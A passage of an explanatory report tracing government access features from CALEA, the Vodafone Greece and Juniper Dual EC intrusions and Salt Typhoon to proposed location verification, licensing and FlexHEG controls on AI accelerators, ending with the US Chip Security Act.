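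Nobody properly tested the companies' main argument. Baker thinks escrow might have been acceptable abroad if, for example, the keys to products sold in Turkey had stayed there under the control of Turkish courts. But companies did not want to try this, and the NSA had no credibility as a judge of foreign markets. The government's 1995 proposal was also an obstacle, because it would have let Turkey hold the keys only if Turkey guaranteed the United States access to them.

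## Access and controls built into later networks and chips, 1994 to 2025

Almost nobody used the Clipper chip, so its history can't show how often officials or intruders would have abused the escrowed keys. Evidence about abuse has to come from later systems with millions of users.

That evidence is skewed because it includes only cases that somebody discovered and made public. A wiretap system that works lawfully for twenty years gets no news coverage, so a list of scandals makes such systems look more dangerous than they are. On the other hand, nobody can count the undiscovered intrusions. The cases below are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

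### Wiretap access in telephone networks

Congress rejected or ignored every bill on key escrow, but it passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), the telephone law that Brent Scowcroft had called a beachhead. CALEA became law on 25 October 1994. It requires telephone companies to be able to pick out one customer's calls, copy them, and deliver them to investigators who have a court order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, companies had to modify their equipment wherever this was "reasonably achievable". Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

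CALEA did not restrict encryption, and it requires a telephone company to decrypt a call only if the company supplied the encryption and has the key. If the chief executive and the lawyer from the earlier example bought their own encrypting telephones, the company could comply by giving investigators the encrypted call, which would sound like noise. The law also barred investigators from dictating the design of equipment, and at first it did not cover internet services. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, extended it to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephones.

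CALEA probably lasted mainly because customers could not choose a telephone company without wiretap access, whereas nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone. Other countries made similar rules, and manufacturers built interception into the switches they sold around the world.

### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software in three of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. For about seven months they used it to listen to the mobile phone calls of around 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007) from testimony to the Greek parliament and technical documents.

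Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, sold wiretapping as two pieces of software. One copied the calls. The other gave the telephone company's staff a form to fill in for each court order, and kept a list of these requests. An auditor could compare the active taps with the list and find any that nobody had requested. Vodafone had received the first piece in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the second, so its exchanges could tap calls but had no list of authorised taps to check against. A Greek decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day the prime minister's office learned about the tapping.

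The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of software in an exchange. They added about 6,500 lines of code, which switched on the copying software directly and sent each conversation to a group of mobile phones they had registered. The code also hid itself from the commands that technicians used to see what was running. On 24 January 2005 the intruders made a mistake while updating their software, and text messages stopped getting through. Ericsson investigated the fault, found the hidden code, and told Vodafone on 4 March.

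Vodafone removed the code four days later, which probably warned the intruders before anyone could trace their phones. The company also lost or destroyed access logs and visitor books. The Greek privacy authority fined it €76 million in December 2006. Nobody has found any recordings, and by 2007 nobody had established who was responsible. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a suspect, an American who had worked at the US embassy.

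This is the clearest known case of outsiders using a lawful wiretap feature for illegal surveillance. People this skilled might have managed without the feature, but they would have had to write and hide more software. Spinellis's blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* notes the reactions of two researchers who had studied Clipper at Bell Labs. Matt Blaze concluded that built-in interception attracts abuse, and Steve Bellovin also stressed logs and procedures. Both points fit the facts, and an ordinary audit might have exposed the taps much sooner.

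### Juniper's random-number generator, 2008 to 2015

On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American network equipment maker, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used the firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices. Somebody had changed a number in the software so that they could decrypt the traffic.

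The number was part of Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST made a federal standard in 2006. A firewall makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is not practical. The generator keeps a secret number s. It produces its output from the point sQ, and calculates its next secret number from the point sP. Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output they can recover sQ and multiply it by d:

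d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict all its later output. The output omits a small part of sQ, but on Juniper's devices an attacker had to try only 65,536 possibilities to recover it. Whoever chooses P and Q can arrange to know d, while the output looks random to everyone else.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, compared dozens of versions of Juniper's software. Juniper had added Dual EC in October 2008, with its own Q instead of the one in the standard. In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's systems and replaced that Q with another. In 2013, after newspapers reported that the NSA had probably designed a weakness into Dual EC, Juniper said its devices were safe because they passed the output through a second generator. But because of a programming error, the second generator never ran.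 The researchers put a Q for which they knew d into a real firewall and decrypted its connections.

Juniper has not explained how it chose its original Q, so outsiders do not know whether anyone could decrypt the traffic between 2008 and 2012. It is also not publicly known how much the intruders read afterwards. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It also reports that the Defense Department, a large customer, had insisted on Dual EC. Both claims rest mainly on unnamed sources, though the reporters also saw an internal document about the hackers.

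Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that the intruders probably worked for a foreign government, and that Dual EC "neither caused nor aided" the break-in. That claim is compatible with the researchers' work, which concerned what the intruders did once they were inside. Editing a company's software allows many kinds of damage, and somebody also added a secret administrator password to Juniper's. The password was visible text, and outside researchers found it within days of the announcement. The change to Q was harder to detect because it replaced one random-looking number with another, and no test of the output could reveal it.

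Dual EC worked like a government access system on Juniper's devices, with d as the key, though nobody has shown that it was one. Debates about Clipper had mostly been about thieves stealing the government's keys. Juniper's intruders did not need to steal d, because they could replace Dual EC's public constant with one whose matching secret they knew.

### Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024

In September 2024, news broke that hackers had entered the networks of American telephone and internet companies. US officials attribute the intrusions to the Chinese government and call the group Salt Typhoon. China denies this, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The FCC (2025) put the number of American companies affected at eight or more. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T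 and Lumen. By August 2025, the FBI warned that the campaign had reached 80 countries, according to a Washington Post report cited in an FCC document.

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use the information about surveillance requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December The Record reported that the hackers had intercepted some audio and text messages, had targeted officials from both presidential campaigns, and probably still had access to the networks.

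The Salt Typhoon hackers took wiretap records, among other things, from telecom companies. People often say they got in through the back door that CALEA required, but nobody has shown this publicly, or shown that they used the wiretap systems to listen to calls. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) described those systems as one of several targets. Without CALEA, the companies would probably still have been hacked, but the hackers would have had less to steal.

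The FCC then reversed itself on whether CALEA required companies to secure their networks. In January 2025 it ruled that CALEA did. The ruling also suggested that a company that neglected certain security practices might be breaking the law, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). On 20 November, after a change of administration and a petition from three industry associations, the FCC (2025) withdrew the ruling. The agency said that the ruling had misread CALEA, that the security rules proposed with it would not work, and that the agency was already helping companies improve their security. Gomez responded in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that companies had too few incentives to fix the weaknesses.

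Wyden has argued that Congress could have prevented the intrusions if CISA had published a June 2022 report on weak telephone security instead of keeping it secret for four years. That is hard to establish, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness described in the report, an old signalling protocol, for early reconnaissance but not to get in.

Intruders have also breached government wiretap systems. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network that it uses to manage wiretaps and that holds surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the Justice Department did not say in its notice to Congress who was responsible or what they might have taken.

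### *Keys Under Doormats* and the reply

In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even Apple could not decrypt them, and the FBI asked for a way to read encrypted data with a court order. The eleven specialists who had written the 1997 report on key recovery responded in July 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*, which they wrote with four others.

The 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats" repeated two arguments from 1997, that somebody would have to keep the means of decrypting old messages and that whoever held the keys would become a target. The second argument had a new example, since hackers had just stolen the personnel files of millions of federal employees from the government. The paper also argued that access would make systems more complex, and that complex systems have more flaws. Programmers around the world would have to build the access feature into thousands of products, and it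 would be hard to test because police would use it in secret.

The group also asked which governments would get access. If an American company has to decrypt messages for the FBI, China can demand the same as a condition of selling there. The group wanted officials to propose a specific design that others could examine, instead of a general requirement.

That same week, James Comey, the FBI director, told senators that the experts might be right, but that he wasn't sure companies had really tried. The FBI did not want to prescribe a design, since companies knew their own products best. That division of labour was reasonable, but it left critics with no design to test.

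In November 2015 the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, reported that his office had been unable to carry out about 111 search warrants for iPhones in a little over a year. Apple had been able to unlock older iPhones for the police, and Vance knew of no case in which this had led to a security breach.

William Barr was attorney general when the government first approached AT&T about Clipper. In 2019, when he held the job again, he made the best version of the argument for built-in access. He said that no product is perfectly secure, so people should weigh the small added risk against the harm done by criminals whom police cannot catch. He also said that companies already guard the powerful keys they use to sign software updates, and that he knew of no case where a thief had defeated encryption by stealing one.

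Barr was right that companies can protect some keys for years. But a company uses an update key fairly rarely and under its own control, whereas it would have to use an access key whenever any of thousands of police agencies sent a valid request. A year later, hackers also exploited an update key without stealing it. They inserted their code into software made by SolarWinds, which signed the software and sent it to about 18,000 customers.

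After the Salt Typhoon hacks, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, but an FBI official specified "responsibly managed" encryption. This is the bureau's term for encryption that companies can decrypt when they receive a court order.

### What police lost without escrow

In 1993, officials predicted that encryption would make wiretaps useless, but by 2010 this had not happened. According to Blaze, this is because a message has to be readable somewhere, usually on an ordinary computer or phone. Police can seize the device, get a copy from a company that stores one, or secretly install software. Blaze prefers these methods to escrow because they work against chosen suspects but not against everybody at once.

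He was writing in 2011, before phones and messaging apps encrypted nearly everything by default. The federal courts' wiretap report for 2019 looks quite different:

| | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 3,194 | 3,225 |
| Wiretaps that met encryption | 6 | 464 |
| Of these, wiretaps that investigators could not decrypt | 0 | 438 |

By 2019, encryption affected about one wiretap in seven, and investigators could hardly ever break it. The 1993 prediction was partly right, but wrong about the timing.

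These figures can understate or overstate how much encryption hinders investigations. They leave out intelligence wiretaps, locked phones and wiretaps that police did not think worth attempting. But a wiretap with some undecrypted messages may still have produced other calls, call records and enough evidence for a conviction. The courts do not count the cases that failed because of encryption, which would be the most useful figure.

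Counts of locked phones have been less reliable. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Police have also found other ways to read encrypted messages. From 2018 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran Anom, a service that sold encrypted phones to criminals and sent the police a copy of every message. About 12,000 phones led to more than 800 arrests. Because the buyers did not know about the copying, they chose a device that the government could read, which opponents of Clipper had said criminals would never do.

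### Five controls built into consumer chips

Governments and companies have also put controls into the chips that people own. Here are five, none of which gave the government a key:

| Feature | Who required it | Who controlled it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip in televisions | Congress, in 1996 | Parents | Yes, but few parents used it |
| Pentium III serial number | Nobody; Intel chose to add it in 1999 | Intel and software makers, with an off switch for owners | No; Intel left it out of the next generation |
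| Emergency-call location in mobile phones | The FCC, in 1996 | Telephone companies | Yes |
| Trusted Platform Module in computers | Mainly Microsoft and large customers | Mostly the owner or employer | Yes |
| Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining | Nobody; Nvidia chose to add it in 2021 | Nvidia | No; it had lost its purpose by late 2022 |

The **V-chip** reads the rating that broadcasters send with each programme and blocks any programme rated above the limit a parent has set. From January 2000, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain one. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, only 15% of parents said they had used it. The chip did nothing until a parent found the menu and set a limit, which is perhaps why few people objected strongly to the hardware.

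Intel's **serial number** met far more resistance, though no law required it. Each Pentium III had a unique 96-bit number that programs could read. Intel said this would help companies track their computers and help online shops recognise customers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days of the announcement, because websites could use the same number to track people across the internet. Intel offered a program to switch the number off, but a German computer magazine reported that other software could switch it back on without the owner noticing. Advisers to the European Parliament suggested that it consider keeping such chips out of Europeans' computers. The number was of little use to the person who bought the chip, and Intel announced in 2000 that its next processor would not have one.

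**Emergency-call location** reveals much more about a person than a serial number does, but it remained in use. The FCC wanted ambulances to be able to find people who called 911 from mobile phones. It let telephone companies choose the method, and many chose satellite positioning in the handset. Owners could see why they might need it, and they soon wanted the same hardware for maps.

Police and private buyers have also used the location data. Police request it from telephone companies, and since 2018 they have generally needed a warrant for long-term records of where a phone has been. Telephone companies also sold access to customers' locations, so buyers could get the data without breaking into any system. The news site Motherboard reported in 2019 that bounty hunters had bought such data, including some precise positions meant for emergency services. The FCC fined the largest companies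 nearly $200 million in 2024, and they challenged the fines in court.

A **Trusted Platform Module** (TPM) is a small security chip, or a part of the main processor, that stores keys and records which software a computer loads when it starts. It can sign this record to produce an attestation, which an employer's server can check before letting a laptop connect. When an industry group developed the chip around 2000, critics feared that software and media companies would use it to decide what people could run on their own computers. That has mostly not happened, although some online games now require a TPM. The chip also benefits owners by protecting the keys to an encrypted disk if a thief takes the laptop.

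TPMs spread slowly until 2021, when Microsoft required them for Windows 11. An owner could still turn the chip off, but might then lose access to programs that required it. China promoted its own standard instead of relying on the foreign one. Researchers with physical access to a computer have extracted secrets from some TPMs. This weakness matters little to an owner who wants protection from remote hackers, but much more if the chip is supposed to control the owner.

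**Nvidia's mining limit** restricted what owners could do with their graphics cards. In early 2021, people were buying so many cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to get them. Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card, its firmware and Nvidia's driver software checked one another to stop people from removing the limit.

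In March Nvidia mistakenly left the limit out of a test driver it released. In May it extended an improved version of the limit to other cards, but programmers gradually found ways around it, and by May 2022 miners could download software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September. The limit had probably discouraged some buyers by then, though its effect is hard to separate from that of changes in the price of Ethereum. Miners earned more money from every card they unlocked, an incentive that few television owners ever had to defeat the V-chip.

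## Governance features proposed for AI accelerators

Nvidia put its mining limit in graphics cards for gamers, but most proposals for government controls concern AI accelerators, which are much more expensive chips for data centres. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts again and again to train the model. This takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. An accelerator can do thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

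Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw pictures on screens. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A leading AI company may train one model on more than 100,000 of them, linked by fast connections so that they work almost like a single machine.

### Why a few companies' chips matter

Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but accelerators are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and deliver. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes chips a promising place to apply rules. Nvidia designs most of the advanced accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Because so few companies are involved, the governments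 of a few countries could get a feature into nearly all the most advanced chips if they agreed on it.

The rules could also exempt most other electronics. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced worldwide. But China also makes accelerators, and a feature in American designs would not control those.

### Enforcing export rules

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. Smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates are uncertain because researchers must infer undetected smuggling from known cases. Epoch AI based its simulations on indictments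 and press reports. In one case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them might divert it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export rules, has a small budget and outdated technology. If chips could report their location, BIS would have a better idea of where to look for diverted chips.

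Supporters also hope that built-in controls would let the government relax some export rules, since officials might not need to keep chips out of a country if they could see how people there used them. O'Gara and colleagues think officials would need extremely high confidence in the controls before they loosened existing rules, and that a more realistic benefit is to avoid extending the rules to more countries.

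### Verifying limits or a ban on advanced AI

The same features could help governments check whether other countries were complying with an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would worry that the other was cheating, and might cheat first to avoid falling behind. Inspectors could visit a data centre and count the accelerators, but they could not tell by looking whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to run an existing one for customers.

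In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI thinks such AI, which would far surpass people at nearly all mental work, could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a size leading companies passed several years ago. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to keep it in a declared facility and let the coalition monitor its use.

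An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so sixteen of them would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. The coalition could therefore leave smaller clusters alone with little risk that one of them would break the limit on training. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models with less computing power, the limits on training and cluster size would both have to come down.

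MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using today's AI, which runs on the same accelerators that could train new systems. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing, whereas if an agreement shut down every large cluster, they would only have to find the chips and make sure they stayed off. They could monitor the chips through features built into them or with separate equipment around them.

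In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines ways to verify AI agreements and judges them workable, but expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Avellar suggests that governments could try some of the methods on exports first. A method that worked for exports could still fail under a treaty, since a government that wanted to cheat would have more money and skill than most smugglers.

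### Location verification

Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals for locating a chip therefore measure how quickly it can answer a message.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took. The random number changes every time, so the owner cannot prepare answers in advance.

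Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, and the chip can be at most half that far away:

200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip may be much closer than this. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment causes delays, and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can also hold back the reply on purpose. All of these make the chip seem farther away than it is. Nothing can make it seem nearer, as long as the reply really comes from that chip, because the signal cannot exceed its maximum speed. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. (Signals travel about 1.5 times as fast through air as through fibre, so an overseer who suspected a radio link would have to allow for 1,500 km.)

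Suppose a chip's export licence lists its location as Johor, in southern Malaysia. If a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip through fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor on a congested network. The overseer can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because a chip in Johor will probably reply quickly at least once. If it never does, the overseer has a reason to send an inspector, but no proof of smuggling. A landmark server in Hong Kong could supply proof if it received a reply within a millisecond, but a smuggler could prevent this by delaying every reply.

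The chip's secret key stays inside it, and the landmark checks signatures with the matching public key, which the manufacturer certifies. The overseer therefore does not need any of the chip's secrets. It learns the chip's identity and the chip's maximum possible distance from each landmark, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. The overseer also cannot stop the chip unless designers add a feature that disables chips in forbidden places.

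Location verification would need fairly little equipment. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Nvidia's chips already have the hardware to communicate with these servers, so the company would only need to update the chips' firmware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

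The scheme depends on the chip's key staying secret. If somebody with physical access extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to avoid this by identifying a GPU from its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

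### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares ways of checking a chip's location. It judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods include in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory management tools, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only in-person inspections and signal timing meet all four criteria. All the others fall short on security, and some are also hard to verify or not accurate enough.

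CSET prefers signal timing, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. Avellar reaches a similar conclusion and notes that an owner could fake video by staging the scene or generating it with AI. In-person visits are harder to fake but need a lot of labour, so they make more sense for risky exports than for routine checks.

CSET concludes that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS was more optimistic, with an estimate of under $1 million. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what inspections and signal timing would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. This result depends on the model's assumptions, since no regulator has yet run either method on this scale.

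CSET thinks people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of signal timing at about 20 miles at best. A signal travels 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a tiny delay inside the chip affects the distance estimate. At that accuracy, an overseer cannot reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

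A more basic limitation is that the check locates the chip but not its user. Accelerators in Malaysia will pass every test even if a company in China is renting them over the internet. A well-resourced owner might also make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Avellar notes that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before they are installed. Some smugglers may divert chips at this stage.

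CSET nevertheless expects the checks to be useful, because they would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them. It recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, then decide after a trial whether to make one compulsory. It also recommends that a single organisation know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. CSET wants an independent company certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, because a chip maker would face a conflict of interest if it had to report its own customers.

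### Operating licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that every high-performance data-centre chip contain a security module. This protected component can check for an operating licence, a small file that permits a particular chip to run until a certain date, and block the chip if the licence is missing.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys accelerators with 90-day licences. Before the licences expire, the company asks the regulator to renew them. The regulator writes a new file with each chip's serial number and expiry date, and signs it with a secret key. Each chip's security module checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built in. If the signature, serial number and date are all correct, the chip keeps working. Otherwise it stops or slows down. The public key can only check licences, so extracting it from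 a chip would not help anyone forge a licence.

The company can carry the file to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never needs an internet connection, which is why O'Gara and colleagues call the system offline licensing. But if the licence expires on a set date, the offline chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Designers could avoid this by letting the licence expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

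The regulator, or a manufacturer acting for it, would hold the signing key. The key holder would learn only which chips had applied for renewal, unless it demanded more. For example, it could require a chip to pass a location check before renewing its licence. CNAS suggests withholding licences from owners who bought chips in violation of export rules or refused to take part in a legally required check.

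Of the features described so far, only licensing can stop a chip by itself, so whoever controlled the signing key would have great power over the chips' owners. A government could shut down a foreign company's data centre by not renewing its licences. A fault at the licensing office could have the same effect. Longer licences would reduce this danger but give smugglers more time to use stolen chips. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, but could not use the key to decrypt anybody's data.

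CNAS distinguishes three settings in which chips might operate, which call for different levels of protection: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A firmware update could add a basic licence to exported chips fairly soon. The next step would be a tamper-evident chip, which shows permanent marks if somebody interferes with it. This would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Without such visits, the chip would have to be tamper-proof, which is much harder to achieve because the owner can work on it undisturbed indefinitely.

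### Metering and attestation of workloads

To verify a limit on training, an overseer would need reliable reports from the chips about what they are computing. Location checks and ordinary operating licences do not provide this information.

In the simplest form of reporting, the chip counts its operations or hours of use, signs the total and gives it to the owner to pass on. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform that many operations.

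But each of those chips would have done only 10²¹ operations. A chip used all month to answer customers' questions might report the same number. Adding up the readings would not help unless the overseer knew which chips had been used together.

O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips should report which other chips they are connected to. If chips encrypted the data they exchanged, each would need the right keys to join a cluster, and designers could use this to limit the cluster's size. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed a related idea called a fixed set, in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others chosen in advance. The owner could use the group for modest jobs but could not combine it with thousands of other chips to train a leading model.

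Attestation, which TPMs already provide in ordinary computers, can show whether a chip is running an approved program. The chip signs a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. An overseer can compare this hash with those of the programs it has approved, but cannot learn from it what an unfamiliar program does.

Inspecting a company's training program could expose trade secrets. CNAS suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that keeps its contents secret even from the rest of the machine. The overseer and the company could agree on a checking program to run there. It would examine the company's code, data or model and release only an answer, such as whether the training run stayed below a set limit. Auditors could also use this method to test a model for dangerous abilities without getting a copy of its weights.

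As with location checks, each chip would hold its own signing key, certified by the manufacturer. The overseer would learn only what the checking program released, so privacy would depend more on the choice of program than on the chip. The reports could not stop a forbidden run unless somebody acted on them, for example by refusing to renew an operating licence. They would also not cover accelerators the owner had not declared.

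### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would let governments change the rules inside chips after the chips are sold. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in *Interim Report* (2024). It would put each accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it.

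If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secrets inside and permanently disabled the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The secure processor could enforce almost any rule programmers could write in code. It might limit the size of training runs or datasets, require a licence for large computations, or make a company test a model for dangerous abilities during training. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that they worked only on other approved chips. Because the processor would enforce the rules on the chip itself, the chip would not have to report to a regulator. Petrie and colleagues say it should never send out information without the owner's permission and could probably work without any connection to the outside world.

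The design is also meant to prevent any one government from controlling the rules. A chip would accept new firmware only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. If five governments each held a signing key and the chips required four signatures, no government could impose a rule by itself, and any two could block a rule. The code would be public, so owners could see what a new rule did before installing it.

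Chips might have to install an update about every three months or stop working, so that owners could not avoid new rules by keeping old firmware. But governments could use the updates to impose increasingly harsh restrictions, and if they deadlocked over an update, every chip could shut down. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a permanent basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of chips in a cluster. This would protect owners from both dangers, but governments could never impose the other rules on anyone willing to work with small clusters.

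Owners and governments would also have to trust that the processor inside the enclosure ran the published code, because they could not open a finished unit to check without destroying it. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring the supply chain instead, with random inspections. They were confident in 2024 that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but did not know how secure it could be without making the chips too slow or expensive.

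### What existed by late 2026

The features were at very different stages of development:

| Feature | In products | Prototypes and research | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool | Identifying GPUs by their hardware | A worldwide system run for regulators |
| Operating licences | Similar licences on some commercial hardware | – | Accelerators that stop without a regulator's licence |
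| Metering and attestation | Signed reports on a chip's identity and software | Methods for proving what data somebody used in training | Reliable reports on whole training runs for a treaty |
| FlexHEG | – | A partial version made from ordinary parts | The complete, tamper-proof design |

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but no outsider has checked this figure. According to Voltgrid News, the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips.

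Many components of the other features were already on sale by January 2024. CNAS noted that iPhones used protected hardware to keep out unauthorised apps, and that Google used it to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. But as with TPMs, manufacturers have not generally designed this hardware to resist attacks by a well-funded owner with a laboratory.

The FlexHEG prototype does not meet that standard either. Petrie and colleagues planned to build it for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, so that other researchers could test and improve the idea. They expected a production-ready version to take several years.

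CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop its simpler security module, including tamper protection, in 18 months to four years. Accelerators that customers already owned could receive new firmware but not the new hardware, so a government that wanted stronger protection would have to wait for owners to replace them.

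## Chip tracking in US law and Chinese reactions, 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025, members of Congress proposed making location verification compulsory for exported AI accelerators. By 5 December 2026 Congress had not passed the law, but Nvidia had built tracking software and announced that some of its foreign customers would have to use it. China had accused Nvidia of selling it chips that somebody abroad could track and shut down.

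Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who designed computer chips when he worked as a physicist, was the first to describe the plan publicly. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Foster wanted two sets of rules. The government would check that exported chips were where their licences allowed, and chips without a proper licence would not start up. Foster admitted that the startup block would be harder to build.

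Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Foster replied that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge said that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. But Google's task is easier, because it controls the buildings and the network and doesn't face a smuggler trying to defeat the check.

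### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later, with Foster among its sponsors. It contained only the first half of Foster's plan.

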